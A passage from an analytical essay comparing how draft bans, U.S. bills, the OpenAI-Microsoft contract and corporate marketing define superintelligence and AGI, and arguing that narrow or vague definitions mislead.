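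The claim about influence fits the draft better. The draft lists four "precursor skills" whose improvement suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence, and one is the ability to manipulate people. A system has this skill if it can, with little human direction, get people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm. The listed harms include sustained social isolation. Anyone who deliberately works to improve a precursor skill could be guilty of facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

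A prosecutor might say that a company does this when it makes a feed harder to stop watching. Two conditions in the draft would probably protect the company. The first excludes opinions and other conduct protected by the right to free expression, so the draft wouldn't cover the shift in political views that researchers found on X. The second is that the skill must not be materially limited by the kind of action involved, and a feed mostly gets people to keep watching. A chatbot that could talk someone into emptying a bank account or attacking a stranger would fit much better.

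An earlier proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defined superintelligence as systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This definition is stricter because a system would have to be able to do all three.

A fourth text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. The bill, which would set up a Pentagon committee on AGI, defines AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. It clearly excludes a video feed, because it describes AGI systems as "distinct from narrow artificial intelligence systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains". "Most" tasks is a higher bar than the "broad range" in the Sanders and Casar bill, so a model could be a superintelligence under that bill without being an AGI under S. 2604.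 Since S. 2604 only sets out what a committee would study and has no penalties, misclassifying a system would only waste some of the committee's time.

| Text | Term | Video recommender | Frontier model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Super Intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| S. 2604 | AGI | No, expressly excluded | Arguable |
| S. 2938, computing threshold | Advanced AI system | No | Almost certainly |
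| S. 2938, definition for study | Artificial superintelligence | No | Probably not |
| Ban Act, first test | Artificial superintelligence | Probably not, unless it is easy to turn into a general system | Arguably yes |
| Ban Act, second test | Artificial superintelligence | No | Depends on evidence of dangerous abilities |
| British draft | Artificial superintelligence | No | Depends on what it could do to the state |

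None of these bills is law, and the two bans are unlikely to pass. Fortune reports that the American one has little chance in a Republican Congress. In Britain, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. It did not rule out narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

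### Milestones in contracts

A contract needs a milestone that both parties will recognise, even if one would rather not. In the best-known example, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and its rights covered OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI, which OpenAI's charter describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board was to decide when that had happened. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

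If the clause had used the narrow sense, in which a system need only be superhuman at one task, Microsoft would have had no rights from the start. An OpenAI program had already beaten the reigning world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in April 2019, three months before the deal.

The companies later tried to make the milestone easier to check. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed to tie AGI to the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit. Profit is measurable, but it has little to do with intelligence. Meta, which makes nearly all its money from advertising, earned just over $100 billion in profit in 2023 and 2024 combined, largely by predicting what people will look at and click on. By this kind of test, recommendation systems had a better claim to be AGI than any chatbot at the time.

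In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any announcement of AGI. In April 2026, after almost seven years of relying on a definition of AGI, they removed most of the contract terms that depended on it and used fixed dates instead. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032.

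### Superintelligence as a selling point

Advertisers have the opposite need, since a slogan works best when it is attractive and nobody can prove it false. In July 2025 Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and wrote that the most useful kind would be one that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". Admirers and critics have long credited Meta's feeds with knowing people deeply, so the slogan presents superintelligence as a continuation of the company's existing business. The slogan doesn't specify any task at which the product must outperform anyone.

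Microsoft's version, Mustafa Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence", comes closer to the narrow sense. Suleyman defines superintelligence broadly, but the systems he wants to build would work on particular problems and stay within limits. One of his main examples is medical superintelligence. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system had solved up to about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while a group of experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the result doesn't show that the system beats doctors as they normally practise.

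A diagnostic system of that kind would be a domain-specific superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if it still outperformed doctors who had their usual help. If it is called a "medical superintelligence", a hospital can see what the product is for, and a regulator can see that nobody is claiming the system could run a government. Dropping "medical" would mislead both.

### Who benefits from a definition

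Critics object that people define superintelligence to suit themselves. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the new federal label as part of an effort to change how the public sees the technology. Litt (2026) argues in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* that the usual language already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice, the fact that people make these systems. On that view, "super" makes this worse by encouraging people to think of a company's product as a mind.

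Opponents of the technology have interests too. ControlAI wrote its definition to get a ban, and building it around disabling the army and the police makes a ban sound like common sense. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted opposite things from the definition of AGI. But a definition can serve its author and still be a good one. A fairer test is whether it could give a result that its author wouldn't like. ControlAI's could, because tests might show that the most advanced models pose no such threat. The executive order's definition can't give a result that AI sellers would dislike, because every AI product meets it, however badly it works.

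Supporters of regulation can reply that a term doesn't have to be precise to be useful as a warning, just as a town can build a flood wall without agreeing on how much water makes a flood. Sobel calls the present situation "an early warning shot" and wants the government to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security while it still has time. The government accepts part of this. Lord Leong, answering for it in the House of Lords in February 2026, said that there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence, but also that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard, 2026).

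The reply is convincing for research budgets, safety tests and diplomacy, where starting too early does only modest harm. It is much weaker for criminal law, because a boundary vague enough to be tolerable for triggering an inspection is too vague to justify a life sentence. This is why S. 2938 ties its fines to a count of operations, and why the British draft requires ministers to specify precursor skills and regulate computing power instead of relying on the central definition alone.

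Precaution also depends on people agreeing about the clear cases. Someone who doesn't know exactly where a flood begins still knows that water up to the roof is a flood. If a video feed and a spam filter become clear cases of superintelligence, people will reasonably conclude that superintelligence has been around for years and that they have survived it. It would then be much harder to warn them about the kind that calls for precaution.

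### What the narrow sense is good for

The narrow sense is useful when the task is named. An emergency planner who reads that a system is "superhuman at predicting hurricane tracks" knows which forecast to trust. Viewers could similarly learn that a feed predicts their behaviour better than their friends do, if somebody tested this. Researchers can use such phrases to choose systems for studying how people rely on machines, and forecasters can turn them into questions with clear answers. Advertisers could also benefit from these phrases, but mainly by omitting the task.

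If the narrow sense of superintelligence is used without naming a task, existing systems already meet it. Every forecast of when superintelligence will arrive would be settled in advance, and every contract that depends on its arrival would be triggered on the day the parties signed it. A ban based on this definition would have to cover chess engines and weather models, or include so many exceptions that they would determine what was banned.

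Lawmakers worried about feeds don't need the word "superintelligence". The European Union's Digital Services Act defines a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises information for users of an online platform. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each such system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A court can apply that rule without deciding whether the system is intelligent, or whether it predicts people better than their friends do.
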